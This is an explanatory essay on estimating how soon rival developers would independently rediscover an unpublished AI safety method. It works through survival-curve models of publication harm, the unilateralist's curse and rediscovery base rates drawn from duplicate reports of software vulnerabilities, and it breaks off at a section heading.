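# Estimating how soon rivals would rediscover an AI safety method before it is published

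## The decision to publish and what rediscovery time means

Rediscovery time is the time until a rival developer would reach a functionally equivalent method if the team that found the original did not publish. It matters because some methods for making AI systems safer or easier to understand also make them more capable or cheaper to build, and publishing such a method gives everyone both kinds of improvement. Publication does little harm if a rival would have found the method next month anyway, but it could do a lot if nobody else would have found it for five years. Almost no one has measured rediscovery time for AI safety methods directly, so estimates rely on evidence from software security, the study of simultaneous discovery in science, and cases in which one group rebuilt another group's AI system.

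Suppose a team at an AI company finds a change to its training procedure that makes a language model much easier to control. In the team's tests, the change also seems to cut training costs by about a fifth, though the team is unsure whether the saving would be as large for a bigger model. The team can publish the method, which would let every developer build more controllable models and perhaps cheaper ones. It can hold the paper back for six months or two years, during which other developers' models stay harder to control. Or it can share the method privately with a few developers it trusts.

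Private sharing is a realistic option in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said in September that the three companies had been discussing safety coordination for several weeks, and that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to do so. Two US senators have nevertheless proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. It would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A training method that happens to save money does not fit these categories well.

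In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) attributes this partly to the simplicity of the early locks, which American officials could explain without revealing anything about the weapons. The team in the example can't separate safety from capability in this way, because the same piece of knowledge both improves control and saves money.

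### How safety work raises capabilities

Safety research can advance AI capabilities in three ways. It can produce a direct insight, as when an attempt to make a network easier to understand also makes it perform better. It can motivate capability research by diagnosing a problem that someone else then works on. It can also speed up iteration. For example, a tool that shows whether a network has learned a given concept lets engineers correct training runs faster, whatever they are training the network to do.

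Bucknall and colleagues use the term "capability externalities" for safety techniques that also improve performance. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers still dispute its net effect. Other safety research raises similar concerns. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as a mutual interest among competitors, but warns that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent feared that research on forecasting new capabilities would enable dual-use advances that offset its safety benefits.

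In the best-documented case, interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, motivated later work on model architecture. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, components of a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the finding to improve a competing architecture, the state space model, which was then worse at language. A state space model needs less computation on long texts because it carries a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every token with every other.

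To find out why, Fu and colleagues built two small tests. In the induction test, a model must recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the associative recall test, it must remember several pairs of keys and values. Two-layer attention models scored 100 percent on both, while two existing state space models scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent on the induction test, where guessing gives 5 percent. Fu and colleagues inferred that the state space models lacked two abilities, remembering what follows a particular event and comparing tokens across a sequence, and designed a layer called H3 to provide them. H3 scored 100 percent on induction and 99.8 percent on associative recall. On ordinary web text, it came within 0.4 points of a Transformer in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer by one point. The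 hybrids also generated text 2.4 times faster than Transformers.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes a follow-up paper, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which thanked researchers for "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". The case study's author thought the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI much closer and that this kind of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Even so, the papers led the author to take the downsides of publishing interpretability research more seriously.

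The guess about the architecture now looks wrong. *Mamba* (2023) tested a variant of the H3 design with a new selective layer, which raised accuracy on a copying task from 57.0 to 99.7 percent. It also used induction heads as a benchmark. Dao, who co-wrote the H3 paper, later co-developed Mamba-2. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that replace most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, because these store only a constant amount of state while generating text. The largest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters, and NVIDIA reports that it has five times the throughput of other leading open models at similar accuracy.

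The induction heads paper was not responsible for all of that. State space models existed before it, and Fu and colleagues took the associative recall test from different earlier work. With that test alone, they or another group might have reached the same diagnosis a few months later. How much the publication changed depends on how long that would have taken, which nobody knows.

### Counterfactual possession

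In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) address the general problem of whether publishing a piece of AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. How much publication helps would-be attackers depends on whether they can absorb and apply the research, and whether they would have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this second factor counterfactual possession and name three ways it can come about.

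An attacker may discover the knowledge independently, depending on who has the expertise and resources. Potential attackers may also share knowledge with each other, so that many can use one attacker's discovery. Another research group may publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a researcher deciding whether to publish should ignore this possibility.

Their attackers are people who intend harm, which rival AI developers usually don't. But in an appendix they extend the framework to those who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of its risks, which makes it usable here. The framework also applies to the benefits of publishing. If the developers who would use the method to make their models safer were about to find it themselves, publishing it improves safety less than the team hopes.

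As a developer's ability rises, one condition on harm becomes easier to meet and the other harder, because a weak developer cannot use the paper and a very strong one would soon have found the method alone. Publication makes the most difference to developers in between, who can apply the knowledge but not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on the kind of knowledge. It includes even the strongest laboratories when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the idea, and it extends to people with hardly any skill when the release works out of the box, as some attack code does.

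A single release can also span several zones. The insight in a paper helps strong developers most, since they could write the code themselves. The code helps weaker developers, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training run. For the team in the example, this suggests that publishing the idea without the code may do little to keep the method from the rivals best able to exploit it.

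Shevlane and Dafoe caution that software flaws are in constant supply and normally easier to find than scientific results, so rivals are more likely to learn of an unpublished flaw than of an unpublished research insight. Rediscovery figures from software security may therefore overstate how quickly rivals would find a safety method. The spread of AI systems that do research on their own could speed up rediscovery by enabling more developers to find a method. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey that still draws on Shevlane and Dafoe, calls the balance between offence and defence unsettled for such systems and notes that no public benchmark yet measures it for fully automated research.

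### Three choices that fix the quantity

An estimate of rediscovery time, or how soon someone else would have found the method, depends on whose discovery counts, what they would have to discover, and when they count as having discovered it. Two careful people who make these choices differently can give estimates that are years apart, even if they agree on all the facts.

A rival here is any developer whose getting the method sooner would count as a harm when deciding whether to publish. This may exclude a close commercial competitor with good safety practices and include a distant one without them. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two fears, and each gives a different list of rivals. If the fear is that safety research will advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, any developer at the frontier may be a rival. If the fear is that one country or company will gain on another, only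 the one gaining is a rival, and how soon anyone else would find the method matters only if they would pass it on to that rival.

The estimate depends a good deal on how many rivals are on the list. If five rivals each have an even chance of finding the method within two years, and their chances are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of them finds it, although the chance for any particular rival is still 50 percent. The estimate should give the time to the first rediscovery if most of the harm would come from a single rival having the method, and a separate time for each rival if the harm grows with every developer that has it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable actors, for whom publication may change little, and overlooking the many with less talent and computing power.

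An equivalent method is one that does the same job, even if it works differently. The relevant job is the one that makes publication worrying, which in the example is cheaper training. A rival who cuts training costs by a fifth through an unrelated trick has therefore rediscovered what matters, even if the trick does nothing for control, while a rival who reproduces the control without the saving has not. The benefit of publishing depends on the control, which may have a quite different rediscovery time. Partial matches need a threshold, and it is better to set one before looking at the evidence, because with a loose definition of equivalence one can find a near-rediscovery almost anywhere.

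The estimator also has to choose whether rediscovery means having the idea, getting a version to work in a small experiment, or running the method in a deployed system. The gaps between these stages can be long. The date is December 2022 if rediscovery means the first working H3 layer, and June 2026 if it means a 550-billion-parameter descendant. Deployment is usually closest to the harm, while preprints and patents tend to record earlier stages. The estimator has to use the same stage with and without publication. A rival that reads the paper still needs time to reproduce and apply the method (its absorption lag), so comparing that rival's deployment date with another's first idea would make publication look less harmful than it is.

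Independent rediscovery also differs from replication and theft, which are two other ways a rival can acquire a method. Replication starts from the published work. When two master's students at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019, they already knew what they were building and that it worked. The time they took is therefore some evidence of how quickly others can absorb published work, but little evidence of how soon the students would have invented GPT-2. Theft, or a leak through a departing employee, involves no discovery, but it still gives a rival the method before publication, so a team that expects its secrets to last only a year should not plan around a five-year rediscovery time. Because theft and leaks depend on security and staff turnover, while rediscovery depends on research effort, it makes sense to estimate them separately and then combine the estimates.

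Hints fall between publishing a method and keeping it completely secret. If the company deploys the method and its prices drop, rivals learn that a large saving is possible, and in machine learning a competent group sometimes needs little more than that. An estimate of rediscovery time that assumes complete silence will then be too long.

### Channels, and the dispute over using them

Publication comes in degrees. In order of rising reach, a team can:

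- circulate a private document among a small circle of people it trusts to keep it confidential;
- post on a specialist forum such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually high share of readers care about safety;
- put a preprint on a public server, which academics generally require before they treat something as research;
- present the work at a major conference, to the widest and most mixed audience.

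The ordering is loose, since one popular thread on social media can bring a forum post more readers than most conference papers get. A team can widen the audience for its work later but can't narrow it, which favours starting with a small audience for work that has high capability potential and publishing the rest widely. A good record gives limited reassurance, because impact is concentrated in a few findings and five harmless minor papers are weak evidence of what a major one would do.

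Interpretability researchers disagree about how much these concerns should limit what they publish. Some would publish almost everything. They think the field has so far done little for capabilities, that many of its techniques make networks perform worse, and that so few people work on it compared with capabilities that each public result improves the balance. Secrecy also slows the development of tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and complain about them. A related view is that the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish, because research that would be harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. On this view, newcomers in particular worry far too much about publication.

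Others argue that if interpretability has not made models more capable, this is because it does not yet explain much. They think that understanding models well enough to write one like GPT-2 by hand would probably bring large gains in capabilities as well as safety, and they want confidentiality agreements and trusted networks in place before such results arrive. The most restrictive proposal is for a research community whose members share findings freely with each other, keep them from everyone else, and commit not to use them to build more capable systems. This proposal rests on the belief that capabilities are easier to advance than safety and attract more people, so a finding useful for both will mostly advance capabilities.

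Much of this dispute is about the size of the capability gain, which rediscovery time would not settle. Rediscovery time does affect how much secrecy can achieve. Someone who expects a large gain still has little reason to withhold the method if they think three other laboratories are a few months from the same result. If they expect a modest gain but think nobody else would find the method for years, they may have more reason to withhold it than the size of the gain suggests.

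## Measuring the harm as months of acceleration

Even if rivals would eventually get a method anyway, publishing it may give it to them months sooner. Much of the 2019 argument about GPT-2 was over whether others would get the model anyway. OpenAI released it in stages because it feared misuse, and critics replied that malicious groups could easily build their own. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the two Brown students rebuilt the model partly to demonstrate this, and so to argue that publishing only part of the work was futile. OpenAI held back the largest version for 264 days (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). That would have delayed a group that needed eight months to rebuild the model much more than one that needed a month, though both would have got it without OpenAI's release.

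The probability that a rival will find a method by a given date isn't enough to show how much publication would speed the rival up. Suppose a team is 91 percent sure that a rival will find its method within 24 months, after which the method will be obsolete. If any discovery within that period would come after one month, publication lets the rival use the method about 3 months sooner on average. If it would come after 23 months, the average is about 23 months.

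### From a survival curve to months

Acceleration is the number of months by which publication brings forward a rival's use of the method. It depends on three things. The survival curve, S(t), gives the probability that the rival won't have found the method t months from now if the team doesn't publish. The absorption lag, L, is the time the rival needs to start using the published work. The useful window, H, is the time until something better replaces the method.

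Take any single month in the future. Publication gives the rival a month of use that it would otherwise have lacked only if it has had time to absorb the paper, the method is still useful, and the rival would not yet have found it alone. The lag and the window settle the first two conditions, and the third has probability S(t). Adding up these probabilities over all the months between L and H gives the expected acceleration:

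A = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = L to t = H

On a graph, the acceleration is the area under the survival curve between the two dates. If the lag is longer than the window, the acceleration is zero. The survival curve has to be based on when the rival could *use* its own version, because the lag is also measured to the date of use.

The easiest case is a constant rediscovery rate r, which gives S(t) = e^(−rt) and

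A = (e^(−rL) − e^(−rH)) / r

At a rediscovery rate of 0.1 a month, the rival's mean wait is 10 months. Publication would accelerate the rival by the same 10 months if the rival could absorb the paper instantly and the method stayed useful forever. A 24-month window of usefulness cuts the acceleration to 9.1 months, because there is a 9 percent chance that the rival would still be waiting when the window closed, and later months don't count. A two-month lag in absorbing the paper cuts it further, to 7.3 months.

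Commey's model is the published work closest to this calculation. It concerns the release of downloadable AI models, which are closer to ready-made than a safety method is, but its structure also applies here. Release adds, for a given user at a given date, the AI model's usefulness times the probability that the user would not have found a substitute by then. That probability is again the survival curve.

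Commey discounts later months at a constant rate instead of using a fixed window. The same algebra applies when a team doesn't know when its method will become obsolete. If a replacement arrives at a constant rate q, the acceleration without a lag is 1/(r + q). For a method that lasts 24 months on average, this gives 7.1 months, compared with 9.1 when the window is exactly 24. The uncertain window gives a lower figure because the rival is more likely to still lack the method in the months that an early replacement removes than in the months that a late one adds.

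In Commey's model, the rates at which rivals get a method through independent routes, such as a user's own development, theft, leaks and a competitor's release, add up. A rival that would discover the method at a rate of 0.05 a month and steal it at 0.05 a month therefore has the same survival curve as one that would discover it at 0.1 a month and never steal it.

The constant rate is a simplification. If a method relies on a component nobody has built yet, the rate is near zero until the component exists, and a drop in the company's prices that makes rivals suspicious could raise the rate overnight. The area under the curve is still the right quantity in these cases, but the team will need a different curve and evidence for it, such as a count of the groups working on related problems.

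### Long waits and different rivals

Forecasters often give a median, the date by which a discovery is as likely as not to have happened. At a constant rediscovery rate of 0.1 a month, the median is 6.9 months, shorter than the mean of 10 months because some waits are very long. The gap grows if some methods are harder to find than others and the team can't tell which kind it has.

Suppose 70 percent of methods like this one take rivals six months on average to find, and the other 30 percent take 100 months on average, perhaps because they depend on an odd idea or on data that nobody else collects. The median wait is still 6.9 months, but the mean is now 34 months. Over a 24-month window, the mixture gives an acceleration of 10.5 months before any lag, not much more than the 9.1 months at a constant rate. Over 60 months, it gives 17.7 months instead of 10.0, and about three-quarters of that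 comes from the hard-to-find methods.

An expert who gives only a median therefore leaves out most of what matters for a method with a long useful life. It also helps to ask for the probability that the rival will still lack the method in five years, which in this example is 0.2 percent at the constant rate and 16 percent in the mixture.

Averaging over rivals loses as much information as quoting a median. Suppose five rivals would each find the method independently at a rate of 0.02 a month. The first discovery among them comes at a rate of 0.1 a month, so over a 24-month window publication brings the first use forward by 9.1 months on average. But without publication each rival would have waited 50 months on average, so publication gives each one an average of 19 extra months of use within the window. The total is 95 months, about ten times the figure for the first rival alone. That total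 is the right measure if each rival does as much harm as the first, whereas 9.1 months is right if only the first rival matters.

The total of 95 holds even if the rivals' discoveries are linked, but the 9.1-month figure assumes they are independent. Commey's constant-rate model also excludes shocks that hit several actors together. If a single former employee would leak the method to all five rivals at once, the first rival to get it might wait nearly as long as the others, and publication would bring the first use forward by much more than 9.1 months.

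Rivals also differ in ability, which affects both the rediscovery rate and the lag. The table gives three invented rivals and a 24-month window.

| Rival | Rediscovery rate per month | Absorption lag | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.1 | 2 months | 7.3 months |
| Middling | 0.02 | 6 months | 13.4 months |
| Weak | 0.001 | 20 months | 3.9 months |

The middling rival gains the most months, as Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone predicts. The strong rival may still account for most of the harm if it can do more with each month.

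### Harm per month and the safety gained

Months of acceleration measure how much sooner a rival gets a method, which is different from how many months of AI progress the method provides. The method in the running example cuts training costs by a fifth, so a rival with a fixed budget can do 25 percent more training. If that rival's effective training budget would otherwise double every year, the extra 25 percent equals about four months of growth. Publication would then put the strong rival about four months ahead of where it would have been, and keep it there for 7.3 months on average.

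The harm per month is the damage caused by the rival being that far ahead for one month. The team can measure it in any unit that also works for the benefits, such as a change in the probability of a serious accident. It then multiplies each rival's months of acceleration by that rival's harm per month and adds the results.

This works best when the harm per month is roughly constant, and often it won't be. One way something can become more valuable by happening sooner, according to Sandberg (2018), is by happening before some other event, and harm can increase in the same way. If a government will require strong safeguards from month 12 onwards, a rival that gets the method in month 10 may do damage that it couldn't do in month 14. The team can allow for this by multiplying S(t) by the harm expected in each month before adding the months up. The harm may also grow faster than the rival's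 lead, as Commey assumes in the main version of the model, in which case several small leaks can do more damage together than the sum of their separate estimates.

Later improvements count too. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing a paper by the family of methods likely to develop from it. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that nobody could control the model's output well enough to run a disinformation campaign, but other groups soon published models that were easier to control. Harm from publishing a safety method may likewise continue after a successor replaces it, if the successor built on the original.

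Whether acceleration is harmful at all is open to dispute, and an estimate of rediscovery time can't settle it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only effects on people who already exist are counted. Someone who agrees might count some of a rival's acceleration as a benefit. But someone who gives weight to future generations, or who thinks a few more years of safety work would reduce the risk a lot, would probably count the same months as a serious harm.

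It would therefore be a mistake to refine the estimate of months while only guessing at the harm. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs. Keeping a model under controlled access was the best policy in 25 percent of the combinations in which sophisticated adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, and in 13 percent of those in which they were fastest. It was best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38 percent of those with the most. These percentages reflect Commey's choice of inputs, not real-world frequencies, but they show that the assumed harm can affect a decision more than the assumed speed of rediscovery.

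The team should estimate the benefits of publishing the same way, with a survival curve for the developers who would use the method to make their models safer. Some of these developers will be rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if one state works out how to align AI systems and tells the others how, they will probably adopt its solution. But a rival may use the method for the saving without using it for control, so the team should multiply the benefit by the chance that the rival will use the method for safety.

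Publication can bring harm and benefit forward by different amounts, even for a single rival. Suppose the strong rival would find an equivalent saving at a rate of 0.1 a month, because many of its engineers work on costs, but would find equivalent control at only 0.03. With the same lag and window as before, publication brings the saving forward by 7.3 months and the control by 15.2. If a month of cheaper training does one unit of harm and a month of better control does half a unit of good, publishing at once does 7.6 units of good and 7.3 of harm, a net benefit of only 0.3 units.

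Waiting six months does better here. It reduces the acceleration to 3.6 months for the saving and 10.0 months for the control, which leaves a net gain of 1.4 units. The delay covers the months when the rival most likely lacks the saving. By the end, there is a fair chance that the rival has found the saving on its own but still lacks the control. However, if a month of better control were worth a full unit, publishing at once would be better, with a net gain of 7.9 units compared with 6.4 for waiting.

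During such a delay the team could share the method privately with developers it trusts. Commey gives a formula for the chance that the recipients put the method to use before its general release and before an adversary finds a substitute. If trusted developers would deploy the method at a rate of 0.2 a month and the rival would find it at a rate of 0.1, a six-month head start has a 56 percent chance of success. Doubling the head start to twelve months raises this only to 65 percent, and no head start can raise it above 67 percent. Helping the recipients deploy faster would raise the chance more than lengthening the head start. The formula suits cases in which protection has to be in place before the adversary acts, as with a software patch, but a method that makes the recipients' own models easier to control is worth having even if the rival finds it first.

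### Other groups' publications

The rival could also read about the method in another group's paper, rather than discovering or stealing it as assumed so far. If another group is about to publish, the survival curve falls faster, and the team's own paper accelerates the rival by fewer months.

Shevlane and Dafoe would not consider how soon rivals would rediscover a method when deciding whether to publish it, because they want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also reject the similar argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Every group can correctly say that the others would have published anyway, while together the groups give rivals something they would otherwise have lacked for years.

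Suppose five groups hold a method. Rivals would find it unaided at a rate of 0.05 a month, and each group expects each of the other four to publish at 0.1 a month. Leaving out the lag and the window, a group considering only its own choice faces a total rate of 0.45, so publishing brings the rivals' use forward by 1/0.45, or about 2.2 months. If all five held back, the rivals would take 1/0.05, or 20 months, on average. The five separate estimates add up to only about 11 months, so they miss about 9 months of the joint harm. A 24-month window lowers the joint figure to about 14 months and leaves the individual figure at about 2.2.

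What a group gains by holding back depends on how many of the others might publish.

| Other groups that would publish at 0.1 a month | Months of acceleration avoided by holding back |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 20 |

Most of the benefit of holding back publication comes from the last one or two groups to join the agreement. An agreement that leaves out one likely publisher loses two-thirds of the total benefit.

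Developers who want the method for safety would read the other groups' papers too, so the benefit of publishing shrinks along with the harm. If both shrink in proportion, expecting others to publish makes the decision matter less without changing which choice is better. But the private reward for publishing, such as credit for being first, does not shrink. Suppose a group values the credit as much as avoiding five months of harm, after subtracting the safety benefit. It would publish if it expected two or more of the others to do so, and hold back if it expected one or none. Five such groups could therefore all publish or all hold back, and in either case no group would have a reason to switch.

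The obvious reply to Shevlane and Dafoe is that one group cannot bind the others. If the other four will publish at these rates, holding back delays publication by 2.2 months, even if restraint would make a good general rule. AI companies already reason this way about their safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicated in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, a company might lower its protections if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic justified this on the grounds that the added risk would be small, and OpenAI on the grounds that the competitor's release would limit how much risk OpenAI could still prevent.

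Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning reliably. A company may overestimate a competitor's model or overlook the protections around it, and one defector may cause many companies to lower their standards at once. The problem is worse for publication decisions, because a team usually can't see what other groups have found and kept to themselves. If the other four would actually publish at a rate of 0.02 a month instead of 0.1, holding back gains 7.7 months instead of 2.2.

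A team that has waited a year and seen no paper from other groups should suspect that they don't have the method or are also holding it back. If four groups had each been ready to publish at a rate of 0.1 a month, the chance that none of them would publish in that year would be less than 1 percent.

The reply also depends on the assumption that one group's restraint has no effect on the others. Even a one-in-ten chance that holding back would lead all the others to do the same raises its expected value from 2.2 months to 4.0. Shevlane and Dafoe's question seems the right one for a professional norm, or for companies that are already talking to each other, since an agreement could gain 20 months. For an isolated team whose decision nobody will notice, 2.2 months is the better forecast, provided the team has real evidence that the other papers are coming. The safest practice is to calculate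 the acceleration with and without other groups' publications, and to avoid quoting the smaller number as a measure of the harm from the whole field's behaviour.

### The unilateralist's curse

Another problem arises even when groups care only about the common good and never use other groups' behavior as an excuse. When several groups can each publish the same method, and each judges independently whether that would be good, the most optimistic group makes the decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

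In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N agents sees V plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, one agent correctly refrains from a harmful action with probability F(−V). All of them refrain with probability F(−V) raised to the power N, so the chance that somebody acts is

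P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If agents' estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and an action's true value is −1, a lone agent wrongly acts 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. None of them is biased or selfish, but errors on the cautious side have no effect, because a group that wrongly keeps quiet can't stop another from publishing.

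In 1939 Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it used, which made an enormously powerful explosion possible. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he told nobody. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

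In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb functioned and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. A team that counts only the laboratories known to have a method may likewise miss outsiders who could work it out and publish it.

An agent can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to act matters only when every other agent has decided not to, so it should estimate the action's value assuming that it is the most optimistic of them all. When the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. To apply this to a paper, a team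 needs a rough idea of how many other groups hold the method, which it also needs for estimating rediscovery time. If more groups hold the method, any one paper causes less acceleration, but the group that publishes is more likely to have misjudged the harm.

Real groups can't put their estimates on such a tidy scale, so Bostrom and colleagues also consider sharing information and deferring to the group. Sharing is awkward here because the dispute may be over whether to tell others about the method. To defer, those able to act can vote, or each can privately guess how a vote would go, which requires no disclosure. Scientists have sometimes reached explicit agreements. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

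Bostrom and colleagues concede that a general rule of deference might not have made history better. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have corrected the balance. They suspect that little of that discouragement remains in modern science, which rewards originality and being first. AI research also rewards being first, and it has no Asilomar-style moratorium on methods like the one in the example. An AI team therefore has more reason to worry about publishing too readily than Ellsberg's example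 suggests, although the argument for deference is weaker if the other groups are withholding the method for commercial advantage rather than for safety.

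## Base rates from software vulnerabilities

All the rediscovery rates in the calculations above were invented. A team with an actual method can make a first estimate of the real rate from how long other people took to repeat similar discoveries.

### Reference-class forecasting

Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this approach in the late 1970s, after noticing that people who plan a project reason from its particulars and neglect how similar projects turned out. The standard example is a team Kahneman belonged to that was writing a school curriculum, which expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After the team made its estimate, a member who knew the history of such projects recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had needed at least seven years.

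Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. It should be large enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the cases to resemble the one at hand.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. For rediscovery, this means the share of cases in which someone else got there within a month, within a year, or never.
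3. Compare the case at hand with the class and adjust.

Under Kahneman and Tversky's rule for the adjustment, the forecaster starts at the class average and moves towards their own guess in proportion to how well such guesses have correlated with the truth. If the average wait in the class is 83 months, the team's own guess is 20, and the correlation is 0.3, the adjusted estimate is 83 − 0.3 × (83 − 20), or about 64 months. Nobody knows the correlation for guesses about rediscovery, but if it is low, the estimate should stay close to the class average.

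This makes the choice of class important, and several are usually reasonable. The method in the running example could be classed as an advance in training efficiency, a result in AI control, or a trade secret of a large company. Other developers may have matched past advances in some of these classes faster than in others. No rule determines which class is correct, but a team can at least choose several before looking at their numbers and check whether the decision changes between them. It should also prefer a class in which rediscovery happens for similar reasons over one that merely sounds similar.

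### Duplicates among reported flaws

The best measurements of rediscovery come from software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider misuse a program. Companies keep dated records of reported flaws and often pay for the reports. When two people report the same flaw, the company usually marks the later report as a duplicate. The duplicate share is the proportion of flaws with at least one independent duplicate report.

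Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) gives an early estimate of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered. Ozment went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found 14 flaws for which the company credited more than one finder, just under 8 percent of the total.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) assembled a much larger set of 2,679 flaws. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, an encryption library with few records, where they also included flaws of medium severity. Two or more parties had independently reported the same flaw in 12.7 percent of cases.

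| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Duplicate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. In 2014 an engineer at Google and a Finnish security firm found Heartbleed within days of each other, after the flaw had been in the library for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google engineer, so this rediscovery is not one of the two duplicates.

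Most of the rediscoveries came early. Chrome's duplicate share reached 6.9 percent within a month of the first report and 10.2 percent within a year, so 68 percent of the year's rediscoveries came in the first month. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 duplicates came more than six months after the first report. The first-month share for Android is 64 percent, but Google supplied Android's dates only in whole months, and only 20 of the 77 duplicates arrived in the same month as the original.

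These are corrected numbers. Herr and colleagues first published the study in July 2017 and had revised it by October because they had relied on the "duplicate" label in the database for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports by the same person. The team went through the Chrome duplicates by hand, counted only those from two different parties, and filtered the Firefox records in the same way. The duplicate share fell by about three percentage points for both browsers, from 17.1 to 14 percent for Firefox.

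The corrected count still depends on judgement. Herr and colleagues count a flaw as rediscovered if Google's testing system and an outsider both found it, even if both used the same kind of tool. They rejected two apparent duplicates of one Chrome flaw because one report concerned different software and nobody could reproduce the second. They also acknowledge that researchers watch each other's work, so two reports may not be fully independent. Anyone counting near-matches to an AI method faces the same decisions, usually without a labelled database.

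Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, repeated the analysis on 25,358 valid reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, using data up to September 2022. They included flaws of every severity and found duplicate shares of 8.63 percent for Chromium's stable releases, the ones most people use, and 9.27 percent for Firefox's. An earlier study of Chrome by Finifter and colleagues found 4.6 percent. Estimates for essentially the same browser range from under 5 to nearly 11 percent, depending on the years and the flaws included.

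The number of people looking also matters. In Chromium, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in stable releases, more than six times the 198 who reported flaws in development releases, the early versions that mostly testers use. Google took an average of 81 days to fix the stable flaws, nearly seven times the 12 days it took for development flaws, so people had longer to find the same ones. Yet the share of duplicate reports was only about twice as high for stable releases. Atefi and colleagues infer that the flaws surviving into stable releases are harder to find, because testers have already removed the easy ones.

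Severity has a less consistent effect. In Atefi and colleagues' data, people rediscovered critical flaws more often than most others, perhaps because critical flaws earn the largest rewards. But in figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the duplicate share was lower for the most serious flaws (16.9 percent) than for the next level down (28.1 percent). Severe flaws may be harder to find but attract more effort, so their rediscovery rate could be higher or lower depending on which effect is larger.

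### Why early rediscoveries are easier to see

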